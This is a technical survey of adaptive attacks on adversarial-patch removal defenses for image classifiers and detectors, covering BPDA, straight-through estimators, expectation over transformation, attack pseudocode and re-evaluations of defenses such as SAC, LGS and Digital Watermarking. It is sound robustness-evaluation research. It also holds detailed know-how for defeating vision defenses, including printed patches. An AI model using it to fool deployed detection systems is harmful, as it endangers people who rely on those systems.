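This works well on mild filters. Liu and colleagues attacked an object detector with 100-by-100-pixel patches on COCO, a standard photo dataset, and measured mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score for detectors. The undefended detector scored 14.4%. JPEG compression appeared to raise this to 37.2%, and smoothing each pixel with its neighbors to 38.1%. When the attack treated each filter as the identity, the scores fell to 18.0% and 17.5%, eliminating most of the apparent protection.

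*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) applies the same substitute to soft-thresholding, which moves every value a fixed amount toward zero and sets small values to exactly zero. Robustness barely changed, which the paper takes as evidence against gradient masking. The identity is a reasonable substitute here if the fixed amount is small.

A mask is different. Rearranging the pipeline equation gives the gap between output and input:

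$$\hat{x}-x = M\odot(c-x)$$

The gap is zero outside the mask, where the identity is a perfect substitute, but inside the mask it equals the difference between the patch and the fill. If the localizer finds the patch, the condition fails on the pixels the attacker controls.

An average over the whole image can hide this. If a patch with a brightness of 0.8 covers 2% of the image and is filled with black, the average change per pixel is 0.8 within the patch but only 0.016 over the whole image. That is about half the usual limit for imperceptible noise.

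In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) deliberately violated the condition. They looked for preprocessing that moves the image far from the original without changing the classifier's answer, for instance by randomly dropping and displacing pixels. They made it random so that the attacker couldn't easily find a better substitute than the identity. Attack success stayed below 7% even after 10,000 rounds of identity-based BPDA combined with averaging over the random draws. This shows that the identity is a bad substitute for such a function, but it doesn't show that the function is robust. A removal mask also defeats this attack, though it wasn't designed to.

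### How steep should the sigmoid be?

The sigmoid must be steep enough to approximate the threshold, but not so steep that its slope too closely resembles the threshold's, which the attacker is trying to replace. At a score of 0.95, where the real mask is 1, the sigmoid gives 0.61 for $k=1$, 0.99 for $k=10$, and 1 to within rounding for $k=100$. As $k$ increases, the sigmoid's slope also becomes more like the threshold's.

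The sigmoid's slope at the threshold is $k/4$, so a steep sigmoid has a large gradient near the threshold and almost none elsewhere. With $k=100$, the gradient is about −18 at a brightness of 0.51 but rounds to zero at 0.8. A steep sigmoid may suit an attack that starts close to the threshold, but a gentle one is safer for a patch that the localizer detects with confidence. At $p=0.8$, the gradient is largest for a steepness of about 3.4, where it is still only −0.36, half of what the STE gives.

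Neither PatchZero nor RADAP specifies a steepness when describing its attack. RADAP's formula applies the sigmoid directly to the localizer's output, without shifting it to center on 0.5. Taken literally, this approximates a threshold poorly, because inputs from 0 to 1 produce outputs from only 0.50 to 0.73. But over this range the slope stays between 0.20 and 0.25, so on a fully covered patch the sigmoid would behave almost like the STE with every gradient divided by four or five. That change would barely affect a sign-based attack.

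The sigmoid evidently worked against at least one localizer. Against glasses-shaped patches, RADAP without its final mask-repair step kept 91.4% accuracy when the attacker ignored the defense, but 16.5% when the attacker used the sigmoid.

Replacing the threshold's derivative works only if the localizer's own gradients are informative. When Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero on attacks against itself, the localizer's gradients were essentially random early in training and misled the attack. They therefore began with patches computed against the downstream model alone, and switched to BPDA once the localizer had started to converge.

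### The gradient comes from an image without the patch

All three substitutes also fail to show how the downstream model would respond to the patch when the mask covers it. The backward pass begins with $\partial L/\partial\hat{x}$, the model's response to small changes in the cleaned image. If the mask covers the patch, the cleaned image has a black square in its place, so the gradient describes how the model responds when that square gets slightly brighter.

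For a mild filter this does little harm, because the filtered image still contains most of the patch. For a mask, the attacker needs to know how much the loss would change if the pixel came back. That is a jump from $L(c)$ to $L(p)$, with $L$ now written as a function of the brightness that reaches the model. The STE estimates the jump by extending a straight line from the fill:

$$L(p)-L(c)\;\approx\;L'(c)\,(p-c)$$

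Bengio and colleagues derive the exact gradient for a unit that is randomly on or off. This gradient contains the difference between the loss with the unit on and the loss with it off. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* describes the straight-through estimator (STE) as a linear approximation to that difference.

The problem doesn't appear in the one-pixel example because its loss, $2\hat{x}$, is a straight line. The estimate at $p=0.8$ is 1.6, which is exact. Suppose the downstream loss is $4\hat{x}^2-\hat{x}$ instead. Bringing back a pixel of brightness 0.8 would raise the loss from 0 to 1.76. But the slope at $\hat{x}=0$ is −1, so the straight-line estimate is a fall of 0.8.

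The STE's gradient is now +0.36 and the sigmoid's is +0.04, so both brighten the pixel and push it further into the detected range. The best patches are still just below 0.5, with a loss of almost 0.5, and neither attack finds them. The right-sign property for a single layer also fails, because the loss first falls and then rises as the pixel returns. Whole-module identity gives −1, which is the right direction only because it misrepresents both the mask and the loss.

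It is hard to say how often this happens with real detectors. But a linear estimate that starts from a uniform black square is probably inaccurate, because it adds up the effects of thousands of pixels as if each acted alone, and a patch's effect depends on the pattern they form together. Attackers can rely less on this estimate by giving the localizer its own loss term.

### Is the identity weaker than a sigmoid?

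The two best-known learned removal defenses come from teams that disagree about which replacement makes the stronger attack. Xu and colleagues believe that SAC's identity mapping (the STE) is weaker than their sigmoid, but they offer no experiment and say they couldn't compare the defenses directly because SAC's code wasn't available. Liu and colleagues chose the STE because it was the strongest adaptive attack on SAC that they had found. More elaborate versions, including one with a smoother formula inside shape completion, did worse, but these changed only the steps after the segmenter. For the segmenter's own threshold, Liu and colleagues describe only the STE.

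So neither paper compares the identity with a sigmoid on the same mask, and the RADAP paper, which uses the sigmoid on SAC, doesn't also test the STE. One of its results suggests that the sigmoid attack was far from optimal. Against irregular, randomly shaped patches, SAC kept 26.3% accuracy under the sigmoid attack but only 21.8% under an attack that ignored SAC, even though an attacker who accounts for the defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

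Evidence from training networks is mixed on whether the identity is a good replacement. Bengio and colleagues got better results when they did not multiply the gradient by the sigmoid's slope, which favors the identity. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), accuracy stayed below roughly 93% with the identity in the hidden layer but exceeded 98% with another estimator. Training also differs from attacking because a network can adapt to a biased gradient over many examples, while an attacker must get through one fixed pipeline.

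The closest comparison on the attack side is with spiking neural networks, whose units output 1 when their input crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, found that the success of white-box attacks on these networks depends heavily on the substitute derivative, even for adversarially trained networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testing with a single substitute can give a false sense of security, and instead tries several shapes and widths until one works. One of its networks kept 15.7% accuracy against an attack designed for spiking networks, but only 9.2% against projected gradient descent with the full set of substitutes.

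Trying several substitutes would be easy for a patch mask too, since only the `substitute` line of the pseudocode changes. The evaluator can run the attack on each image with the STE and with a few sigmoids of different steepness, then keep the patch that is most effective against the real pipeline.

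## How does an attack pass through shape completion, inpainting and random steps?

An attacker can apply the straight-through estimator (STE) to shape completion and can ignore the derivative of most fills with little loss. Generative inpainting takes more work because computing the exact gradient can require a lot of memory. For random steps, the attacker must average over many draws.

### What shape completion guarantees

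Shape completion removes every square that nearly matches the segmenter's raw mask. It measures the mismatch by Hamming distance $d_H$, the number of pixels at which two masks differ. If the defender knows that patches have side $s$, SAC tries every $s$-by-$s$ square in the image and accepts those with

$$\frac{d_H(M_{raw},\,M_{square})}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a tolerance. The completed mask is the union of all accepted squares.

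Take a 3-by-3 patch. Suppose the segmenter marks seven of its nine pixels, misses the two right-hand corners, and raises no false alarms elsewhere.

| Candidate square | Differing pixels | Distance divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 2 | 0.22 |
| One column to the left | 4 | 0.44 |
| One row up or down | 6 | 0.67 |
| One column to the right | 8 | 0.89 |

With $\gamma=0.25$, SAC accepts only the true position, so the completed mask covers exactly the patch. With $\gamma=0.5$, it also accepts the square to the left and so removes three background pixels.

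Liu and colleagues prove that the completed mask covers the whole patch whenever the raw mask differs from the true one in at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. The true square is one of the candidates, so SAC accepts it when this condition holds. A smaller mask could not give the same guarantee, because any accepted square might be the real patch.

The guarantee assumes that the patch is a square of a size on the defender's list and that the raw mask is close enough to the true one. Nobody has proved the second assumption, since the raw mask comes from the segmenter, a neural network that the attacker is trying to fool. If the segmenter misses the patch completely, the distance between the masks is $s^2$ and $\gamma$ would have to be 1, which would make SAC accept every square and black out the entire picture.

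Because results are sensitive to $\gamma$, SAC tries up to 15 values, starting with 0.1, 0.37 and 0.56 and ending at 0.99, and stops as soon as it accepts any square. This weakens the guarantee, which holds only for the value at which the search stops. Suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels, and the attacker gets the segmenter to mark only a 75-by-75 square inside it. SAC's list of square sizes includes 75, so that square matches perfectly and the search ends at 0.1. The completed mask then extends at most three pixels past the marked square, leaving more than a third of the patch visible. The true square, with a mismatch of 0.44, would have qualified only in the third round.

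It may be hard to steer a segmenter that precisely. But Liu and colleagues noticed that adaptive attacks on the full defense produced patches with more structured noise than attacks on the segmenter alone.

### The gradient of shape completion

The Hamming distance itself is easy to differentiate. If the segmenter marks $N$ pixels in the whole image, $n$ of them inside a candidate square, then

$$d_H = s^2 + N - 2n$$

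In the example, the distance is $9+7-14=2$. Marking one more pixel inside the square lowers the distance by 1, and marking one more outside raises it by 1.

The gradient dies at two thresholds. One checks whether a square is within the tolerance, and the other checks whether at least one accepted square contains a given pixel. (When SAC combines several patch sizes, there is one more.) Liu and colleagues put an STE at each of them. Working through the algebra for a single patch size, the effect of raw mask pixel $j$ on completed mask pixel $i$ becomes

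$$\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial M_{raw,j}} = 2\,\frac{(s-a)(s-b)}{s^2} - 1$$

if the two pixels are $a$ columns and $b$ rows apart, with both numbers at most $s$. Beyond that distance the effect is −1.

For $s=100$, the effect is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel, 0 when they are 50 pixels apart in the same row, and −1 when they are 100 or more pixels apart. An attacker who wants to uncover pixel $i$ should therefore lower the localizer's scores nearby and raise them far away. This makes sense because false alarms count as mismatches. In the small example, a single false alarm elsewhere raises the distance at the true position to 3, or 0.33, so SAC with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.25 would return an empty mask. The search over $\gamma$ protects against this, since 0.33 is within the tolerance in the second round.

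Liu and colleagues worried that the STE spreads the gradient too widely. With $s=100$, each pixel lies in 10,000 candidate squares, and the STE weights them all equally even if SAC accepted only one. So they also tried a smooth maximum, which concentrates the gradient on the accepted squares, but that attack did worse. They used this approximation in the forward pass too. With 10,000 candidates and none accepted, for example, it gives about 0.2 instead of 0, so the attack was optimizing against a slightly different defense.

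Another variant also applied an STE to the search for $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions in 48 settings of the search, on 200 overhead images, and the extra STE usually weakened the attack. Their final attack therefore treats $\gamma$ as fixed during the backward pass. The gradient leaves out the possibility that a small change to the patch would end the search a round earlier or later, although such a change does affect the forward pass once it happens.

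### Dilation

Dilation replaces each mask value with the largest value in a small window around it. The maximum has a derivative, but in a binary mask many pixels tie for largest, so which one receives the gradient is arbitrary.

The attacker can avoid the ties by taking the maximum of the scores first and applying the threshold afterward. The mask is the same, because a window contains a score above the threshold exactly when its largest score is above it. The gradient now goes to the highest-scoring pixel in the window, whose score the attacker has to lower first. If the window is 5 by 5, all 25 scores have to fall below the threshold before the defense keeps the center pixel.

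Dilating the mask by a few pixels doesn't always cover the whole patch. On satellite images, PatchZero's localizer found 99.8% of patch pixels when the attack did not account for the defense and 98.8% when it used BPDA. Xu and colleagues noted that the missing 1%, especially at the patch's border, could affect accuracy, and they list leaking pixels among PatchZero's three common failures.

### Fills that copy from the surroundings

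A black, gray or mean-color fill is a constant, so its derivative is zero and the attacker loses nothing by leaving it out.

Classical inpainting computes the fill from nearby pixels. Jedi, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, works from the edge of the hole inward and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of outside pixels within a certain radius. Roughly,

$$c_i = \sum_{k\,:\,M_k=0} w_{ik}\,x_k$$

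where the weights $w_{ik}$ add up to 1. The sum includes only pixels that the mask keeps. With the mask held fixed, a fully covered patch has no influence on the fill, and the derivative with respect to its pixels is zero, just as for a black fill.

If the mask misses part of a patch, inpainting can spread that part's colors into the hole. Suppose again that the one-pixel rim of a 100-by-100 patch escapes the mask. With a black fill, the attacker controls only the 396 rim pixels. With inpainting, the rim is also the nearest source of color for the 9,604 pixels in the hole. If a pixel just inside takes 60% of its value from a white rim pixel and 40% from a background of brightness 0.2, its brightness is 0.68, compared with 0 with a black fill. The attacker can produce only smears this way, not fine patterns, but the smears can cover about 24 times as many pixels as the rim. Dilating the mask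 before filling would remove the rim and prevent this.

Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, attacked a pipeline that uses this kind of inpainting to protect optical flow networks, which estimate how things move between two video frames. Differentiating the inpainting step was too slow, so in the backward pass they replaced its derivative with the identity for kept pixels and zero for inpainted ones. This keeps the direct path from the pipeline equation but drops the fill's derivative, so the gradient doesn't account for leaks. Inpainted pixels also get no gradient, so Scheurer and colleagues added a loss term that rewards smooth patches, because the defense looks for abrupt changes in color.

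The approximation was good enough to break the defense on FlowNetC, the only network the defense had helped. The average error in the estimated motion was 4.66 pixels when the attack did not account for the defense and 55.26 pixels when it used the approximation, not far from the 73.74 pixels for the undefended network.

### Does a better fill improve accuracy?

The evidence conflicts. Zheng and colleagues tested nine defenses for object detectors, filling the masked area with black, gray or inpainted pixels. Black worked better than gray, while inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others. They concluded that the fill matters much less than the rest of the defense, and that slow, faithful restoration is unnecessary when the only aim is to remove the patch.

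Two other papers report larger gains. In *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023), inpainting raised a classifier's top-3 accuracy by 16% compared with masking alone. Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024), in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, measured a detector's average confidence in the correct class, counting wrong answers as zero. It was 81% on clean photos from COCO and 63% with a patch. Blacking out the patch with SAC raised it to 66%, classical inpainting to 80%, and a diffusion model to 85%. (The abstract gives a much smaller gain for classical inpainting than the results do.)

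A higher score than on the clean photos suggests that the diffusion model redrew objects in a more recognizable form rather than simply restoring them. Kazoom and colleagues also used attacks that were not designed around the defense, so their comparison doesn't cover attackers who exploit leaks.

The gain from inpainting probably depends on what the patch hides. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that inpainting is needed when a patch covers something important, and that it keeps a classifier from treating the mask as part of the scene. In their tests, inpainting added about two points of accuracy on one classifier. On another, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points under one attack and lowered it by 0.7 under a second.

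### Differentiating through a neural inpainter

A neural inpainter consists of differentiable layers, so in principle the attacker can compute its exact gradient, but the length of the computation makes this difficult. DiffPAD fills the hole with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it over many steps, here guided by the pixels around the hole. The backward pass normally needs the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB model working on 256 by 256 pixel images needed up to 25 GB for just five steps.

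Most research on this problem is about purification, in which a generative model alters the entire image to remove faint adversarial noise. The methods for computing gradients also apply to inpainting, but the accuracy figures don't.

Activation checkpointing lets attackers use less memory but takes more time, because it stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses it to differentiate exactly through every denoising step of several purifiers, and needs BPDA only for JPEG compression. *DiffAttack* (2023) also saves memory, by going forward and backward through the chain of denoising steps one segment at a time. If the model draws random noise, the recomputed steps have to reuse it, or the gradient will be for a different image.

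The adjoint method needs only constant memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) points out that in practice it depends on the numerical solver, which can be unreliable. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) found a stronger attack by applying the adjoint method at every denoising step.

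Even an exact gradient can vanish over a long chain of steps. For restoration loops, Athalye and colleagues recommend searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. This suits purifiers better than inpainters, because an inpainter overwrites the hole whatever the patch looked like and would leave a patch unchanged only if it were identical to the fill.

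### Gradients with a missing piece

Some restoration methods follow a gradient themselves. They repeatedly adjust the image to make it score better on some measure of naturalness $E$, for example by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,E'(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is a pixel after $t$ adjustments and $\eta$ is the step size. The true derivative of one step is $1-\eta E''(z_t)$. If the attacker's software treats $E'(z_t)$ as a constant, it computes 1 instead. With $\eta E''=0.5$ at every step, the true derivative over ten steps is about 0.001, but the software returns 1. With $\eta E''=1.5$, the true derivative of a single step is $-0.5$, so the software also gets the sign wrong.

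In one published evaluation, an attack on the purifier in *CLIPure* (2025) failed to build the second-order part of the computation, which hid how vulnerable the purifier was. *TARO* (2026) points out that an attack with this gap is not a true white-box attack, and that the gap is a separate problem from random noise. Averaging over more noise draws won't fix it, because every draw lacks the same term.

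### Replacing the inpainter or skipping it

When computing the full gradient is impractical, the attacker can differentiate an approximation of the diffusion process that takes less computation. The most successful approximation uses the same diffusion model with fewer, longer steps that remove the same total amount of noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed this "surrogate process", and *NADD* (2026) calls it the most precise approximation available and uses it wherever full gradients are impractical. The error comes from the difference between the shortened chain of steps and the real one.

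A separate network trained to imitate the restoration is riskier. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, as the BPDA substitute for a diffusion purifier. Accuracy was higher under attack (69%) than without one, so the substitute's gradients were useless. One plausible reason is that a network can produce images similar to the purifier's but respond differently to small input changes, and the attack relies on that response. The same paper then attacked a weaker, nine-step purifier by differentiating through every step. That attack succeeded but took two days on two A100 GPUs.

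The option that takes the least compute is to skip the inpainter in the backward pass. One way to do this is to treat only the fill as a constant, as Scheurer and colleagues did. This gives the exact gradient when the mask fully covers the patch and doesn't move. It misses how the uncovered part of a partly covered patch affects the fill, and how the fill would change if the mask uncovered more pixels.

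Alternatively, the attacker may treat the whole defense as the identity, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) does for a purifier. The adaptive attack in DiffPAD similarly assumes that the defense's output equals the clean input. For patch removal, this leaves out both the localizer and the fill. "BPDA through the inpainter" may refer to either version, but only the version with a constant fill can give the attacker any information about the mask.

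### Averaging over random draws

A diffusion model usually fills the same hole differently each time, so a patch tuned to one draw may fail on the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximizes the average loss over all draws. For a random transformation $t$, with $f$ the loss of the downstream model, write the average loss as $\bar{f}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}[f(t(x))]$. Athalye and colleagues note that its gradient equals the average of the gradients from single draws, which $K$ draws can estimate:

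$$\nabla \bar{f}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla f(t_k(x))$$

So the attacker draws $K$ transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each, and averages them.

Suppose the true average gradient at one patch pixel is +0.1, and single draws follow a Gaussian distribution around it with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $K$ draws then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K}$. The attack moves the pixel by 0.01 according to the sign of that average.

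| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a step in the right direction | Average net movement in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 1.37, more than the full brightness range |

With one draw per step, the pixel's random movement is almost as large as its progress, and its final position varies by about 0.14 from run to run. With 20 draws per step, it advances steadily. Each additional draw helps less, though, because halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

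The attack has to average the gradients from the random draws before it takes the sign. If three draws give a pixel gradients of +3, −1 and −1, the average is positive, but a majority vote of their signs would move the pixel the wrong way.

An attack that uses EOT still needs BPDA to supply a substitute derivative for the threshold within each draw. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients only if the loss has no jumps, and a hard mask creates jumps. In the one-pixel pipeline with random noise, the averaged gradient had the wrong sign, and more draws would have given a more precise estimate of that same wrong gradient.

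### Random defenses and printed patches

Papers use EOT for two purposes, one of which is to handle randomness inside the defense, such as noise in an inpainter. The defense determines the distribution of this randomness, and an attacker who ignores it probably underestimates the damage a patch can do.

The other purpose is to make a printed patch work in the real world, where its position, size, angle and lighting vary. Here the attacker chooses the distribution of these variations. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark includes some patches trained under rotation and scaling, others trained with warping that imitates cloth, and others trained for different distances, backgrounds and lighting. A patch that must work under all these conditions is usually weaker in any single one. Liu and colleagues therefore test SAC with patches each made for one image and one location, a strictly stronger attack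 than one patch for every image and location.

Researchers can therefore use EOT in an evaluation without addressing the defense's own randomness. For instance, an attack might average over 50 rotations of a sticker and still be flawed because its code fixes the inpainter's random seed during optimization, while the real defense doesn't.

### Both techniques in one loop

With $A_v(p)$ for the photograph showing patch $p$ under viewing conditions $v$, and $D_u$ for the removal pipeline with random draw $u$, the attacker wants

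$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\; L\big(h(D_u(A_v(p))),\,y\big)$$

The loop extends the one for BPDA in the previous section:

```
repeat 200 times:
    total = 0
    repeat K times:
        v     = random position, scale, lighting   # printed patches only
        u     = random numbers for the defense
        x     = paste(photo, patch, v)
        s     = localizer(x, u)
        hard  = complete(s >= 0.5)           # real shape completion
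        soft  = complete_with_STE(s)         # substitute derivatives
        M     = soft + constant(hard - soft)
        fill  = inpaint(x, hard, u)          # exact, surrogate or constant
        x_hat = (1 - M) * x + M * fill
        total = total + d L(model(x_hat), label) / d patch
    patch = clip(patch + 0.01 * sign(total), 0, 1)
    every 10 steps: save patch
score every saved patch on new random draws, keep the best
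score that patch once more on further draws
```

The forward pass always runs the real defense. For a purely digital attack on one image, $v$ stays fixed and only $u$ varies. If the defense isn't random either, $K$ can be 1.

The last two lines guard against lucky draws. The best of 20 saved patches may have scored well partly by chance, so the final figure should come from random draws that weren't used to choose it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* rescored its attacks on three defenses with 32 fresh draws, and accuracy stayed within 2.6 points of the original figures. Clean images should be rescored the same way, because a random defense sometimes makes the model misclassify an unattacked image. *Keep It Real* had this problem with its nine-step purifier.

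A thorough attack of this kind takes a lot of compute. *ADBM* (2024) used 200 attack steps with 20 random draws each and full gradients through the whole denoising process, which comes to 4,000 forward and backward passes per image. Under that attack, adding denoising steps to an existing purifier did not significantly change its robustness, so the extra steps had mainly increased the compute needed to attack it. Ready-made attack suites aren't necessarily a shortcut. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, succeeded less often against diffusion purifiers than plain projected gradient descent with EOT did.

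## Did the first removal defenses survive attacks that took them into account?

In 2020, fairly simple attacks broke the two earliest removal defenses, Digital Watermarking and Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS). Later papers still reported that LGS holds up well under BPDA. The results probably differ because the attacks used different derivatives for the smoothing step.

### Digital Watermarking

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) treats a patch like a watermark stamped on a photo. The defense runs the classifier once and computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the predicted class. In ordinary photos the influential pixels are scattered, while a successful patch concentrates them in a dense cluster. The defense thresholds the map, closes small holes, ignores clusters below a minimum area, blacks out the remaining clusters,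 and classifies the image again.

Hayes tested this on 400 ImageNet photos with VGG-19, a standard classifier, and patches covering 2% of the image. The defense corrected 98% of attacks that aimed for a chosen class with 90% confidence, but only 63% of attacks that stopped at the first wrong answer. Hayes attributes the gap to the defense's need for a strong signal, which makes weaker patches harder to find. An attacker could presumably exploit that. The defense also made the classifier misread 12% of clean images. When Hayes supplied the patch's true location and inpainted it, 99% of the attacks that stopped at the first wrong answer failed, so the defense's main weakness was in locating the patch.

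Hayes considered an attacker who knows about the defense, and argued that the usual attack would fail because the attacker gets no further information to optimize with once the mask covers the patch. The gradients are indeed zero while the patch is covered, but that doesn't show that no harmful patch exists.

Hayes then got around the defense by scattering the attacked pixels so that they never formed a dense cluster. Spreading 2% of the pixels over the whole image reduced the share of corrected attacks from 98% to 4.6%, but those pixels no longer form a patch. When Hayes kept them within 5% of the image, the defense still corrected 91% of attacks, so the problem of confined patches seemed solved.

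### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer, Khan and Porikli introduced the other defense in *Local Gradients Smoothing*. It looks for sharp changes between neighboring pixels, which are common in adversarial patches. ("Gradient" in the name means this change in brightness across the image, not the gradient of a loss.)

LGS computes the size of the change at every pixel and rescales it to a score $g$ between 0 and 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets $g$ to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less. Finally it darkens the remaining pixels in proportion to their scores:

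$$\hat{x}_i = x_i\,\big(1-\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(\lambda g_i)\big)$$

The strongest setting tested was $\lambda=2.3$. At this setting, a pixel of brightness 0.8 with a score of 0.2 darkens to 0.43, and any pixel with a score above about 0.43 turns black. In the pipeline equation, LGS uses a black fill and a mask with values between 0 and 1.

LGS appeared to remove almost all of the threat from patches near the image border in tests with the Inception v3 classifier on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It raised accuracy from 11.0% to 70.9% with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, and from 0.8% to 69.4% with patches of 60 by 60.

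Naseer and colleagues also claimed that LGS was by far the most resistant to BPDA of the defenses they compared. On 1,000 images, BPDA succeeded 18% of the time against LGS, compared with 73% against JPEG compression and 88% with no defense. Their attack treated the whole defense as the identity function in the backward pass, which is a poor approximation of a defense that darkens the patch. An attack also succeeded only if the classifier predicted a fixed target class, so the 18% probably leaves out some images that the classifier still got wrong.

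### The 2020 re-evaluation

Chiang, Ni and colleagues attacked both defenses again in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They used the original classifiers, VGG-19 for Digital Watermarking and Inception v3 for LGS, and counted any wrong label as a success. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which makes the attacker weaker and so can't explain why the defenses failed.

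They began with attacks that ignored the defenses, and mostly reproduced the published figures. Then they ran the same iterative, sign-based attack with the defense included in the backward pass. ImageNet accuracy was as follows:

| Patch size | LGS, attack ignores it | LGS, attack includes it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
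| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues attacked Digital Watermarking by treating its non-differentiable operation as the identity. For LGS, they differentiated through the smoothing. They explain that the block selection has no usable derivative, but that the smoothing provides enough gradient information.

### Why LGS has a usable gradient

Inside a flagged block, as long as the pixel isn't fully black, the derivative of LGS is

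$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = (1-\lambda g_i)\,\delta_{ij} - \lambda x_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Darkening the pixel only weakens the direct path, and the last term shows how a smoother patch would avoid being darkened. A hard mask would remove the pixel and make both terms zero.

A toy patch shows why the identity fails to capture this. Let neighboring pixels alternate between two values that differ by a contrast $d$, and suppose each pixel's score is also $d$. If the attacker wants as much contrast as possible to reach the classifier, with $\lambda=2.3$ the result is:

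| Contrast in the patch | Flagged? | Contrast after LGS | True slope | Slope with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | yes | 0.08 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.22 | yes | 0.11 | about 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.03 | −0.84 | 1 |
| 0.50 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attack that starts from a smooth patch and follows the true slope raises the contrast to about 0.22 and stays there. If it uses the identity instead, it passes that point and keeps sharpening the patch until LGS blacks it out. The missing derivative of the block threshold hardly matters, because crossing the threshold lowers the contrast only from 0.10 to 0.08. In the one-pixel pipeline with a hard mask, a patch that crossed the threshold lost its entire effect.

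As the last row shows, though, a patch that starts out too sharp is already black, and its true gradient is zero. Scheurer and colleagues, who attacked LGS on optical flow networks, found that this clipping destroyed more of the gradient than any other step. They used $\lambda=15$, which blackens every flagged pixel with a score above 0.07, which would explain why they needed the extra loss term for smooth patches. On FlowNetC, the average error was 3.75 pixels when the attack ignored LGS and 23.36 when it took LGS into account. That is still well below the 73.74 pixels without a defense, so LGS gave some protection on this network. On the other six networks, LGS made the error larger even under the attack that ignored it.

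### Why the identity was enough for Digital Watermarking

Direct differentiation would have been much less useful here. The saliency map is itself a gradient of the classifier, so an attacker needs a second derivative to calculate how changes to the patch affect the mask. VGG-19 uses piecewise linear operations, so if the defense computes saliency from the class score before the final softmax, the map stays constant under tiny changes to the image. The gradient through the mask would therefore be zero even with a straight-through estimator at the threshold.

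The identity avoids the saliency map. This could easily have failed, as it did in the one-pixel pipeline. Chiang and colleagues don't analyze why it worked, but one of their observations suggests a reason. Digital Watermarking always removes something, and when it finds no patch, it removes important parts of the picture. An attacker can therefore look for a patch that is too weak to dominate the first classification. The mask then covers the real object, leaving much less of it to outweigh the patch in the second classification. As long as the patch is uncovered and the mask doesn't move, the identity gives the correct gradient of that second classification with respect to the patch.

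Even when the mask covers the patch, the identity approximation lets the attack keep updating the patch, whereas the true gradient would leave it unchanged. Some of those updates may happen to produce a patch that the mask no longer covers.

### LGS at 77% under "BPDA"

Three years later, Chen and Wei (2023) reported very different results for LGS in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*. Their own defense, RLID, trains one network to find the patch from its edges and its effect on deeper features, and another to inpaint it from the surrounding area. They tested on 800 photos of German traffic signs with a ResNet-50 classifier and patches covering 5% of the image. They write that under BPDA, LGS lost about seven percentage points and RLID about three.

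The figure of "about seven" for LGS is right for only one of the two attacks. The table below combines three of their experiments and gives accuracy in percent. AdvP is the patch attack by Brown and colleagues, and LaVAN is the one by Karmon and colleagues.

| Attack | No defense | Watermarking | LGS | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP, one patch for all images | 45.12 | 80.25 | 83.63 | 92.88 |
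| AdvP, one patch per image | 2.38 | 79.88 | 82.38 | 91.25 |
| AdvP with BPDA | 4.38 | 5.00 | 77.37 | 89.38 |
| LaVAN, one patch for all images | 50.75 | 80.13 | 85.25 | 92.88 |
| LaVAN, one patch per image | 2.63 | 67.88 | 85.25 | 89.13 |
| LaVAN with BPDA | 8.75 | 15.00 | 68.50 | 88.00 |

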